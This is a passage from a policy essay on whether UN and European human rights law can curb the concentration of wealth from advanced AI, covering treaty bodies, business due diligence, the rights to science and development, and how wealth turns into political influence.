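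Evictions suit this procedure because they have an obvious victim, a date and a remedy. A worker who lost her job to AI could use it to complain about a benefit too small to live on. The Madrid case shows that she could also challenge a government policy that had favoured investors over people in need. The Protocol lets the Committee open an inquiry into grave or systematic violations across a country. An inquiry would be a better way to examine economic policy, but the Committee can open one only into states that have separately agreed to the inquiry procedure.

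### Late reports and a shortage of cash

In February 2026 the Covenant had 173 member states, but only 31 had joined the Optional Protocol, two more than in September 2024. Twenty-one states had never submitted their first report, and 15 of those reports were more than ten years late. Forty-nine periodic reports were also overdue. These numbers had fallen since September 2024, when 25 first reports and 54 periodic reports were overdue.

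The Committee could not keep up if all 173 parties to the treaty reported on time, every five years, because it would have to review about 35 states a year. It reviewed 13 in 2024 and scheduled eight for 2026, with around 40 reports already waiting. At eight a year, it would need more than 21 years to review every state once.

The main cause is a shortage of cash. Member states approve the UN's budget, but some pay late or not at all, so the UN cancels meetings it has already planned. Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026) blames the United States and China, which owe the two largest contributions, together about 42% of the regular budget. The two leading AI powers can therefore weaken the Committee by paying late, whether or not they intend to.

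The UN treaty bodies lost over 30% of their meeting time in 2025 and about 40% in 2026. The 2026 cancellations postponed 51 reviews of states and decisions on more than 100 complaints, according to *UNGA81* (2026), an article by ISHR, a Geneva organization that supports human rights campaigners. The Committee's February session shrank from four weeks to two and a half. The Committee had also decided to let states answer a tailored list of questions instead of writing a full report, but it cannot afford to start (United Nations' *Closing of session* (2026)).

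In February the Committee did not know whether its next session, planned for October, would happen. The session took place in November instead. The UN scheduled it for the 2nd to the 13th, with reviews of Austria, Eswatini, Mexico and Pakistan (United Nations' *80th session of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (2026)), and the Austrian ombudsman spoke on the 5th.

Governments have taken only small steps to fix the funding shortage. On 30 June, the General Assembly amended a longstanding rule to ease the cash shortage, but severe funding problems remain, according to Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026). In September, 185 organizations called on states to support the treaty bodies politically and financially (ISHR's *HRC63* (2026)). The draft resolution before the General Assembly in November merely repeated commitments from two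 years earlier.

ISHR reports that the gap between reviews of a state could reach 14 years. With a gap that long, if the Committee reviewed a state just before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it would not review that state again until 2036.

### The United States and China

The United States has not ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, so it does not have to report to the committee that monitors the treaty, and the committee cannot hear complaints against it. Even if AI founders in California came to own most of the country's capital while other Americans lost their homes, the committee would have no procedure for reviewing the US government's response.

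Other UN bodies can partly fill this gap. The United States has joined the UN convention against racial discrimination, which covers housing, health care and work, so that treaty's committee can examine gaps between racial groups. The Human Rights Council also has governments review every other UN member, whatever treaties that member has ratified. In November 2026 the United States refused to take part in its review, saying that doing so would imply support for the Council. The Council postponed the meeting until January (CNA's *US skips UN human rights review, drawing criticism* (2026)).

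A special rapporteur can also examine a country that has not ratified the Covenant, if its government allows a visit. One rapporteur, Philip Alston, visited the United States in December 2017 and criticized tax cuts that favoured the rich. The US ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, replied that it was "patently ridiculous for the United Nations to examine poverty in America".

China has ratified only the Covenant on social rights, so that Covenant's Committee can ask its officials about wages and pensions, but the Human Rights Committee cannot review mainland China's elections or its treatment of critics. When it ratified, China declared that it would apply the right to form and join trade unions in line with its own law, which allows only one official union federation. Workers in China therefore lack one of the few Covenant rights that could narrow the gap in pay.

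The Committee's criticisms of inequality in China have mainly been about inequality between groups. In 2005 and 2014 it objected to the effects of household registration, which ties many public services to a person's official home and disadvantages people who move from villages to cities. At its latest review, in 2023, its most prominent criticisms concerned labour programmes for Uyghurs and boarding schools for Tibetan children. None of these criticisms was about who owns China's technology companies or how rich their founders may become.

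The United States, China and the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind is based, have not joined the Optional Protocol, but France and Germany have. An unemployed translator could therefore take a complaint about her benefits to the Committee if she lived in Paris, but not if she lived in London, San Francisco or Beijing.

### The Committee's slow start on AI

In its 2020 general comment on science, the Committee warned that AI could deepen social inequality by increasing unemployment, and called on states to regulate large technology companies. It has not yet turned this warning into detailed guidance. In February 2026 it held what its chair called "an initial reflection" on AI and social rights.

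In 2025, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights published *General comment No. 27*, on the environment and sustainable development. Surasky's *The Unforgivable Silence of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* criticizes it for omitting AI entirely. He points out that AI uses huge amounts of energy and water, and that automated systems already influence who receives help after climate disasters. He wants the Committee to publish guidance on these problems and on the responsibility of technology companies.

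These are good reasons to mention AI in a document about the environment, but Surasky is mostly concerned with pollution, biased algorithms and surveillance. The Committee could do everything he asks without addressing the concentration of wealth. The omission of AI also doesn't show that the Committee does not care about inequality, since its 2025 statement on tax dealt with inequality directly.

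*In a 'broken system'*, which Ordóñez Vahí wrote for a Geneva think tank in early 2024, made the broader criticism that only the UN's independent experts, such as the special rapporteurs on extreme poverty, had examined inequality to any great extent. She argued that the treaty bodies should do far more. She was probably too harsh about the Committee, which had been advising governments on redistribution for years. Its chair, Preeti Saran, also told governments in February 2026 that wealth was becoming more concentrated.

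Detailed guidance on AI would take time. For its general comment on the environment, the Committee held five regional consultations, five workshops with children and a day of public discussion. Its next general comment will be about armed conflict. Some governments may also resist guidance on AI. At the February meeting, one state's representative said that general comments should not interpret the Covenant expansively, and that they were partly to blame for the backlog of reviews. This objection would clearly apply to a comment that derived a limit on AI fortunes from the Covenant, which dates from 1966.

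### Whether joining a treaty changes what governments do

*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), by the law professor Oona Hathaway, found that countries that had ratified a human rights treaty often behaved no better than similar countries that had not, and sometimes worse. The study used data on 166 countries over nearly 40 years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. It adjusted for other differences between countries because governments that join treaties may already treat people better than those that don't. Hathaway suggested that ratifying can be an easy way for a government to relieve pressure for real change.

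Part of this result may come from how researchers measure abuse. In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that monitors have become stricter, so a government can receive the same score as before even though it tortures fewer people. After he corrected for this, countries that had ratified the convention against torture appeared to abuse people less than countries that had not.

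The political scientist Beth Simmons reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). To separate a treaty's effect from countries' reasons for joining it, she used factors such as how difficult a country's constitution makes ratification. She found improvements in several areas, including girls' schooling and child labour. In her account, a treaty can put an issue on the government's agenda, give lawyers a new argument in court, and encourage people to organize.

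Simmons found the largest effects in countries that were partly democratic or changing their political system. People there have reasons to demand their rights and some freedom to do so. People in stable democracies often have these rights already, and people in firmly authoritarian states cannot safely organize. This is discouraging for limiting inequality from AI, because the United States has long been a stable democracy and China is firmly authoritarian.

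The evidence on social rights is thinner. *Does ratification of human-rights treaties have effects on population health?* (Palmer and colleagues, 2009) compared 170 countries on measures including child and maternal deaths, HIV, child labour and the gap between the sexes. It found no consistent association between ratifying treaties and any of these outcomes, although richer countries had better health. A modest benefit might be hard to detect, because child mortality depends on many things besides law.

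*International Human Rights and Domestic Income Inequality* (2015), by the sociologist Wade Cole, found that membership of the Covenant was associated with lower income inequality. This counts against the claim that human rights law can only set a floor and cannot narrow the gap between rich and poor. But a government that favours redistribution may be more likely both to join the Covenant and to tax the rich, and no statistical method can completely rule this out. Household surveys, the usual source of data on income inequality, also tend to miss the very richest people. And since 173 states have already joined, few remain that could benefit from joining, though the United States is one of them.

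*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) combined 224 studies of treaties on many subjects and found that treaties on trade and finance generally worked, but most others did not. An enforcement mechanism was the only design feature that seemed likely to improve the others, and it is what the Covenant most lacks.

### How recommendations work through domestic groups

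Defenders of the treaty bodies expect campaigners, lawyers and opposition politicians to use a committee's findings to put pressure on their government, rather than expecting the government to obey out of respect for the committee. Creamer and Simmons (2020), in *The Proof Is in the Process*, argue that repeated reviews improve governments' conduct through this domestic pressure, and also by making officials collect data and learn what the treaty requires. Their research links participation in reviews to less torture and stronger rights for women. If they are right, each postponed review does harm. Their account also assumes that governments have reasons to listen to campaigners, which advanced AI could change.

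In Japan, for example, women at Sumitomo Electric sued the company in 1995 for placing them on a clerical career track, where they earned far less than men with the same schooling. They lost in an Osaka court in 2000. The Working Women's Network, a local group that supported them, took the issue to the UN committee on discrimination against women. In 2003 the committee criticized Japan's separate career tracks and asked the government to add to its laws a definition of indirect discrimination, which means rules that seem neutral but mainly harm one group.

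That December the women settled on appeal. Sumitomo Electric promoted two of them and paid each ¥5 million (about $46,000). In 2006 parliament amended the equal employment law to ban some forms of indirect discrimination. The committee could not have achieved this alone, and the women might have won something without it. But the order of events fits the theory well, because the group supplied the committee's evidence and got back a criticism that judges and politicians found harder to dismiss.

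In 2019, the Spanish government changed its eviction rules in much the way the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights had recommended two years earlier in its Ben Djazia decision. Courts now had to inform social services about tenants at risk. If a tenant was vulnerable, the court would delay the eviction by a month, or by three months if the landlord was a company. Spain's housing movement had campaigned against evictions for years, so the Committee deserves only part of the credit. The delays helped tenants but did not reduce any landlord's wealth by much.

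Campaigners for a tax on AI fortunes could use the Committee's 2025 statement on tax in the same way, but it would give them weaker support. The statement says only that governments "could consider" a minimum tax on the very rich, whereas the Japanese women could point to a treaty that required their government to end discrimination in employment.

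## What human rights rules on AI require of states and companies

The UN committees question governments, but companies build advanced AI and employers decide which workers it replaces. Only states and a few bodies such as the EU can join human rights treaties, so an AI developer cannot breach the Covenant. Its government can breach it by failing in its duty to protect people from companies.

Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), a state is not automatically responsible when a company abuses someone's rights, but it may breach its own obligations if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress the abuse. Governments generally choose those steps themselves. For example, a worker whose employer secretly recorded her conversations would probably sue under her country's privacy law rather than a treaty.

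Courts in several countries, from Colombia to the United Kingdom, have recently ruled that companies can be held responsible for human rights harms in their operations or supply chains, according to UN News (2025). Such cases usually depend on national law. In November 2025, for example, the High Court in London found the mining company BHP liable under Brazilian law for a dam collapse that killed 19 people.

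Judges can also use human rights standards to interpret a company's ordinary duty of care. In 2021 a court in The Hague relied partly on the Guiding Principles when it ordered the oil company Shell to cut its carbon emissions by 45% by 2030. An appeal court agreed in 2024 that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, but removed the 45% target because it could not determine how much any one company should cut. A court that found a similar duty for AI developers would struggle to decide how much inequality each should prevent.

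### Due diligence step by step

The Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles in June 2011. They apply to every company and cover all internationally recognized human rights, including the social rights in the Covenant. But they create no new legal obligations, so a company that ignores them breaks the law only if some other law requires the same conduct.

Their main tool is human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for harm to people's rights. A company should first adopt a human rights policy, and should help to repair any harm that it causes or contributes to. Suppose a supermarket chain buys an AI tool to screen job applicants:

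| Step | What a company should do | What the supermarket might do |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | Look for actual and possible harm, and consult the people affected | Discover that the tool rejects mothers returning to work twice as often as other applicants |
| Act | Stop any harm it causes, and press its business partners to stop theirs | Switch off the tool and ask the developer to fix it |
| Track | Use figures and feedback to check whether the response worked | Compare rejection rates every month |
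| Communicate | Give people enough information to judge the response | Publish the rates |
| Remedy | Help to repair the harm | Interview the mothers it wrongly rejected |

What a company should do depends on its part in the harm. The supermarket caused this harm, so it should stop. If the developer trained the tool on biased hiring records, it probably contributed, and should end its contribution and use its influence over customers. A cloud company that only hosts the tool has a weaker link to the harm, but should still use any influence it has. In *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights recommends that companies buying AI act together, because one customer may be too small to change a developer's practices.

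Many companies do much less than this. The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, which rates large companies, reported in 2020 that nearly half of those it assessed scored zero on due diligence. In 2025, businesses told the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights that many had only begun to identify how the AI they buy affects human rights. Exceptions include the clothing company H&M, which reviews all its AI projects against a checklist.

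### Whether replacing workers counts as harm

Suppose the supermarket chain then replaces its 2,000 bookkeepers with AI agents. It breaks no law, discriminates against nobody and makes more profit. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), the UN human rights office's guide to the principles, defines an adverse impact as an action that removes or reduces someone's ability to enjoy their human rights.

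This definition could cover some job losses. A bookkeeper who is dismissed, finds no other work and receives no benefits may lose her home. Her dismissal would then have reduced her ability to enjoy the right to housing. Obeying the law would not be a sufficient defense for the company, because the United Nations principles set a responsibility "over and above compliance with national laws". The company also could not make up for the harm by donating to a food bank.

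But if every dismissal that makes someone poorer counted as a harm, so would a lot of ordinary competition. A bakery that sells better bread may put its rival's staff out of work, and few people would say it has abused their rights. The right to work does not entitle anyone to keep a particular job. In a country with adequate benefits, the bookkeeper could lose her job without any violation of her rights, while in a country without them the government would have failed her first. Defenders of the broader interpretation could reply that the principles hold companies responsible whether or not governments meet their own obligations.

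No court or UN body appears to have settled this. The Working Group warns that AI at work can affect people's livelihoods and wants unions involved when companies introduce it, but its workplace examples are about hiring, monitoring and allocating tasks. It mentions job displacement and widening economic inequality as risks for poorer countries if they have no say in decisions about AI.

The most defensible position is probably that a company is responsible for how it replaces workers, but not for replacing them. The OECD's *Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises* (2023) already ask companies to give reasonable notice of mass layoffs and to work with unions and governments to reduce the damage. Workers can complain to a government office called a national contact point, which can offer mediation but cannot order the company to pay.

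Responsibility would also be hard to assign. If 1,000 employers each replaced 20 bookkeepers with software, no single employer would have caused mass unemployment. The developer that sold the software to all of them might have foreseen it. But if its sales counted as a contribution, it would be expected under the principles to stop selling a lawful and useful product, which few governments would accept.

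Even a strict interpretation would do little about the wealth gap. If employers in the country of 100 workers paid two years' wages to each of the 30 people who lost their jobs, they would pay a one-time total of 36, which is 4% of one year's income from capital. The money would help those 30 people a great deal but hardly affect the owners.

Another part of the principles may be more relevant to inequality. Under it, companies should not undermine states' ability to meet their human rights obligations, and should make their lobbying consistent with their human rights policies. Critics could use this against a developer that hid profits from a tax authority, leaving the state less money for benefits. It would be harder to use against a developer that openly campaigned against a wealth tax, since companies are allowed to take part in public debate.

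### What the newer rules add

Governments and international bodies have since tried to make these duties more specific or more binding:

| Instrument | Legal force | Status | Anything on distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN human rights office's report on AI | None of its own, but it interprets existing duties | Published on 18 June 2026 | Nothing in its main recommendations |
| Council of Europe's AI convention | Binds states that ratify it, once it is in force | Open for signature since September 2024, but not yet in force in May 2025 | A general aim of equitable outcomes |
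| Impact assessments under the EU AI Act | Bind public bodies and some companies | Originally due in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 | No |
| EU due diligence directive | Binds very large companies through national laws | EU negotiators agreed on cuts in December 2025, with companies due to comply from July 2029 | Living wages, but no limit on profits or wealth |
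| Draft UN treaty on business | Would bind states that joined | Still under negotiation in October 2025 | No |

The UN report's main argument is that due diligence is a duty of states as well as a process for companies. The Human Rights Council requested the report in *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), a resolution it adopted without a vote. García Salamanca explains in *State Obligations in the Digital Age* that the UN human rights office traces the duty to much older disputes between states. In one, Albania was held responsible for failing to warn British ships about mines in its waters. The duty requires a state to act on harm that it knows about or ought to know about.

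This could help people who lose their jobs to AI. Economists and a UN panel have already published forecasts of falling wages, so a government could hardly claim that it didn't foresee mass unemployment. But the harm would still have to be to someone's rights. A government that foresaw hunger and did nothing would clearly be at fault, but no treaty forbids a government from letting owners of capital receive 90% of national income.

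The report also asks states to regulate companies throughout the AI supply chain, including developers and data brokers, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. States should require impact assessments and independent audits, and avoid AI systems whose risks they cannot reduce. The recommendations listed in the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* cover discrimination, transparency, public purchasing and remedies, but not who owns AI companies. Yet that September the High Commissioner, Volker Türk, complained that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). García Salamanca adds that the report proposes no binding way to make reluctant states comply.

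The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states, opened its AI convention to countries outside Europe. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day, but the convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them. The Working Group points out that each state can decide how far, if at all, to apply the convention's measures to other companies, which would include most employers and AI developers.

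In article 10 of the convention, states agree to measures "aimed at overcoming inequalities to achieve fair, just and equitable outcomes". The article is about equality and non-discrimination, and the measures only have to be in line with a state's existing human rights obligations. A campaigner could read the wording as a promise to narrow the gap between rich and poor, but article 10 probably doesn't limit wealth unless those obligations already do.

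The EU AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly to companies without needing national laws. Under article 27, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess how certain high-risk AI systems could affect fundamental rights before using them. Companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must do the same. The assessment must describe who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what the organization will do if something goes wrong. The Working Group criticizes the Act for not defining any assessment result that would rule out using a system.

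The Act regulates AI that judges workers much more strictly than AI that replaces them. An AI system that ranks bookkeepers for dismissal counts as high-risk, so its developer has to test it and the employer has to tell staff about it. An AI agent that does all the bookkeepers' work would generally not be high-risk. A private supermarket would not have to carry out an article 27 assessment even for the ranking system.

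The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive turns parts of the Guiding Principles into law. The original 2024 version covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. Later cuts to the directive raised these thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, removed an EU-wide rule on compensating victims, and limited fines to 3% of turnover. Victims can still sue where national law allows it.

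The thresholds are poorly suited to advanced AI. An EU company has to exceed both, so one with 400 employees and a turnover of €20 billion would be exempt. A company could escape the directive by automating enough of its own jobs. For companies from outside the EU, only turnover within the EU counts, so the largest American developers will probably be covered. But they would not have to examine how customers use their AI, because the directive covers suppliers and distribution, not the use of a finished product. For example, a developer might have to check the pay of people who label its training data, but it would not have to check what happens to the bookkeepers its software replaces.

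The proposed UN treaty would apply more widely. In 2014 the Human Rights Council voted by 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to start negotiating a binding treaty on business and human rights. China voted in favour, while the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany voted against. The drafts would require states to make due diligence compulsory and give victims better access to courts. A finished treaty would bind states, which would then have to regulate companies, so its requirements might reach an American developer only through the laws of countries where the developer did business.

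### The SyRI case and decisions about individuals

Human rights rules on AI are most effective against secret or biased systems that governments use to make decisions about particular people. The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined up to 17 kinds of personal data, including records on work, taxes, debts, housing and benefits, to flag people who seemed likely to commit benefit or tax fraud. Officials used it in poorer neighbourhoods and did not tell people when it had flagged them.

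Campaign groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued. Philip Alston, then a UN special rapporteur, submitted a brief supporting them. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had refused to disclose how the risk model worked, so neither the people affected nor the judges could check it. The court also saw a risk that the system would discriminate against people because they were poor or had a migration background. The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal. In 2022 it set up a public register of the algorithms that government bodies use.

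The judges in SyRI could solve the problem by stopping an identifiable system that targeted a group of people. They did not have to decide how large a benefit should be. If the government had instead published a simple rule cutting everyone's benefit by 10%, the court's reasoning would not have helped the claimants.

Stopping a faulty system can still be worth a lot of money to poor people. Australia's "robodebt" scheme estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging their annual earnings, then demanded repayment of benefits they had often been entitled to. After a class action, the government agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunding about A$750 million to some 381,000 people. The Working Group lists the class action among cases on automated decisions, but the claimants relied on ordinary Australian law, so it is better evidence for challenging automated decisions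 than for human rights law. It also returned money the state should never have taken, rather than redistributing wealth.

The EU's directive on platform work has similar strengths and weaknesses. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Under the directive, only a person, not an algorithm, may decide to end a delivery rider's contract. This protects a rider whom software wrongly rates as slow. But if the company replaced all its riders with robots, a manager could lawfully approve every dismissal.

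### Market concentration and EU rights

These rules mostly deal with one AI system at a time, but large AI companies get much of their power from controlling several things at once, such as computing, data and access to customers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) relates this concentration to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, but does not generally let people sue a company over its business decisions.

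Researchers without enough computing power cannot check developers' claims about their best models, which weakens freedom of science under article 13. Employers who depend on a supplier's secret software may be unable to explain its decisions to their workers, who have rights to information, collective bargaining and fair working conditions under articles 27, 28 and 31. Data centres can delay new housing or raise electricity bills, which affects access to essential services under article 36.

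Marciniak sees the greatest risk where people need a service, cannot easily replace its provider, cannot see how it makes decisions, and have no effective way to challenge them. He does not think that a company's size alone violates anyone's rights. These criteria are useful for judging a company's power over its users, but they are a poor test of inequality, because a developer could be open, easy to replace and quick to correct its mistakes while nearly all of its profit went to a few shareholders.

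He wants workers to be able to negotiate over how their employers use AI and share the gains, but he explicitly avoids claiming a right to "a specific share of every technological gain". In 2023, for instance, Hollywood writers won an agreement that studios could not use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Some of his other proposals could reduce large fortunes indirectly. If customers could easily move their data and software between cloud providers, competition might lower prices and therefore profits.

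The burdens of AI may be easier to share than its profits. Ohio has introduced special electricity tariffs meant to make data centres pay more of the cost of the infrastructure built for them. In Chile, an environmental court required officials to consider climate change when they assessed a data centre in Santiago. Both decisions addressed a specific burden that might otherwise fall on local people, whereas shareholders' profits impose no such identifiable burden on anyone.

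Marciniak's article is a narrative review, so he selected and interpreted sources rather than collecting every relevant study by a fixed procedure. It explains well how concentration could affect people's rights, but cannot show how often it does or how large the effects are. He chose sources partly because they clarified the link between concentration and rights, so he may have missed cases where concentration did little harm. He acknowledges that the evidence for his examples varies in strength, and he carefully separates risks from proven violations. The article therefore supports closer regulation of large AI companies but does not establish that their dominance breaks EU law.

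### The right to benefit from science

Two less familiar rights come closer to supporting a claim on AI's gains. The first is the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, under article 15 of the Covenant. The Universal Declaration gives everyone a similar right to "share in scientific advancement and its benefits". States owe the duty to fulfill the Covenant right to people under their authority, and the Covenant also recognizes the value of scientific cooperation between countries.

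In its 2020 comment on science, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights interpreted "benefits" mainly as scientific knowledge and useful products such as vaccines. It says states have a basic duty to ensure access to the applications most needed for health and other social rights. On this interpretation, a state might have to make an AI doctor available to people who cannot afford one, but would not have to give them shares in the company that built it.

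Access to AI services would make people better off without taking much from owners. Suppose the country of 100 workers gave everyone free AI services worth 0.5 a year. The worker who owned nothing would have 1.5 instead of 1.0, and the richest owner would have 361.5 instead of 361. The ratio between them would fall from 361 to 241, but the owner would still have 360 more than the worker.

Article 15 also protects authors' "moral and material interests" in their work. Alexandra Xanthaki, the UN special rapporteur on cultural rights, applies this to the people who made the writing, music and images that companies use to train AI. In *Artificial intelligence and creativity* (2025), she concludes that human rights law has not effectively restricted the collection of this data. The Committee said in 2005 that the right protects human authors and not companies' intellectual property, so an AI developer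 could not use it to defend its own patents.

Authors have had more success with copyright law. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a claim that it had downloaded pirated copies. The settlement gave some of the money from AI to authors, but only to those whose works it covered. A bookkeeper whose work helped create records used to train a model would have no similar claim.

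Courts have rarely enforced the right to science by itself. In *Artavia Murillo v. Costa Rica* (2012), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled against a ban on in vitro fertilization. It mentioned the right to benefit from scientific progress but relied mainly on other rights, such as the right to private life. In a 2019 complaint about Italy's rules on fertility treatment, the UN Committee found a violation of the right to health but rejected the claim under the right to science as inadmissible. Both cases were about access to a treatment, not who should profit from it.

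### The right to development

The second right has much stronger wording on distribution. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Right to Development* (1986) calls for national policies based on "fair distribution of the benefits" of development. Article 8 goes further, calling on states to ensure equality of opportunity in access to basic resources, jobs and "the fair distribution of income". That last phrase is probably the clearest reference to vertical inequality in any major UN human rights text.

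But the Declaration is not a treaty, and it does not define "fair". States owe duties to their own people and are supposed to cooperate with one another, but a poor country has no court where it can demand a share of a rich country's AI profits. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) notes that governments have disputed the right to development more than cultural rights, although it has strong support in poorer countries. The United States cast the only vote against the Declaration, and eight states abstained. Bailliet, the UN's independent expert on international solidarity, has linked AI to rising global inequality and argued that states and companies have duties to widen access to technology.

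The right to development is legally binding in Africa. Article 22 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights gives it to all peoples, and two communities have successfully used it against Kenya. One was the Endorois, herders who had lost their land around Lake Bogoria to a game reserve in the 1970s. In 2009 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights found that Kenya had violated their right to development and recommended that it return the land, compensate them and pay them royalties from businesses in the reserve. More than ten years later, Kenya had not returned the land.

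In a binding 2017 judgment, the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights found that Kenya had violated several rights of the Ogiek, a forest community, including their right to development, by evicting them from the Mau Forest. In 2022 the Court ordered Kenya to pay about 158 million shillings (roughly $1.3 million) and to recognize the Ogiek's title to the land.

The Endorois decision comes closest to giving people a share of economic gains, because the Commission recommended royalties as well as compensation. A community whose recorded songs or stories helped train an AI model could try a similar argument against a government that failed to protect them. They would have to show that the company had used something they owned, as the reserve had used the Endorois' land. A call-centre worker in Nairobi who lost her job to the same model could not make that claim. She might argue that the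 Kenyan people as a whole had a right to development, but the Commission would then have to decide what share of a foreign company's profits they deserved, and the Charter would bind only Kenya.

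## Political rights when economic power is concentrated

Almost every measure described so far depends on a government that will act against the interests of its richest residents. A parliament has to pass the wealth tax, ministries have to obey the courts, and regulators have to enforce the due diligence law. If the owners of AI could prevent all this, most other rights would lose much of their value.

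### How money becomes influence

Campaign spending is the most visible way that wealth becomes political power. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million to help Donald Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 US elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group with over $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

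It is hard to show that donations change how politicians vote. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In roughly three-quarters of the tests, donations had no significant effect or seemed to reduce support for what the donor wanted.

Donations buy access to congressional officials. Kalla and Broockman tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016) with a campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of them donors. They randomly chose which offices were told that the visitors were donors and which were told only that they were local constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when their office was told the visitors were donors. Randomization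 makes this much better evidence than a comparison of donors with non-donors, but the experiment doesn't show that the meetings affected legislation.

Lobbying can be profitable even if it rarely works. Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, found that lobbying barely changed a policy's chance of becoming US law, but the average return still exceeded 130% because the policies were worth so much. If an AI developer faced a $10 billion tax, a $50 million campaign that made the tax one percentage point less likely would reduce the developer's expected tax cost by $100 million.

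Owners can also influence what voters hear. Cable companies introduced Fox News in some American towns before others. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Kaplan compared 9,256 towns and found that the Republican vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more where the channel was available. Chatbots may be more persuasive. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a model that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, so the effect in a real campaign could be smaller.

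People who own infrastructure can exercise power without persuading anyone. In 2022 Musk declined a Ukrainian request to activate his Starlink satellite internet service near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Whether or not he was right, he made a military decision for a country at war as a private citizen. The owner of an AI system that ran a country's hospitals or power grid would have a similar power to refuse service.

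### Whether policy follows the rich

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known study of whose preferences the government follows. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans about a proposed policy change. For each proposal, they estimated support at the middle and the 90th percentile of the income distribution, noted the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

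Gilens and Page found that a policy change was adopted about 18% of the time when a fifth of affluent people supported it, and about 45% of the time when four-fifths did. The views of average citizens made almost no difference once the study accounted for those of affluent people and interest groups.

But Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) showed in *When Do the Rich Win?* that majorities of both income groups agreed on about 90% of the same questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent majority won 53% of the time and the middle-income majority 47%. This is compatible with Gilens and Page's result, because they measured how policy responded to levels of support, not which majority won. Still, the 2017 figures make it hard to describe the United States in those years as an oligarchy.

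Neither study provides much evidence about billionaires, since a household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 a year. The opinions of the very rich differ more from the public's. *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (Page, Bartels and Seawright, 2013) is based on interviews with 83 people around Chicago whose median wealth was $7.5 million. Only 17% of them thought the government should redistribute wealth through heavy taxes on the rich, compared with 52% of the public. The sample is small, but the disagreement is largest on the policy that would matter most if AI concentrated wealth.

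Limits on campaign money might not be enough to equalize influence. In *Not Just Money* (2021), Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer found that German policy also followed the preferences of better-off people more closely, although private donations matter much less in German elections. This may be because politicians know more rich people than poor people and come from similar backgrounds to the rich.

Wealth clearly brings extra influence, but this evidence is far from showing that the wealthy control the state. In 2010, for example, Congress partly funded its expansion of health insurance with new taxes on high earners and investors. These studies also describe countries where most people worked and paid tax.

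### What AI might add

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve people both because people vote and because a state cannot run without workers to tax, soldiers to defend it and officials to carry out its decisions. They cite the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that this need pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. If machines filled all three roles, elections might continue even though the state no longer needed its citizens in order to function.

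Before AI, 75% of tax revenue in the country of 100 workers comes from wages. After AI, only 18% does, and the richest owner alone pays a third of all tax. The government would then lose more revenue if that owner moved abroad than if every worker lost their job.

Security forces would be automated later, because robots would have to do physical and dangerous work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments cannot treat the families of their soldiers and police too badly, and that a soldier can refuse to shoot. Automated forces would remove both limits. AI surveillance might also let a government stop a protest before it starts.

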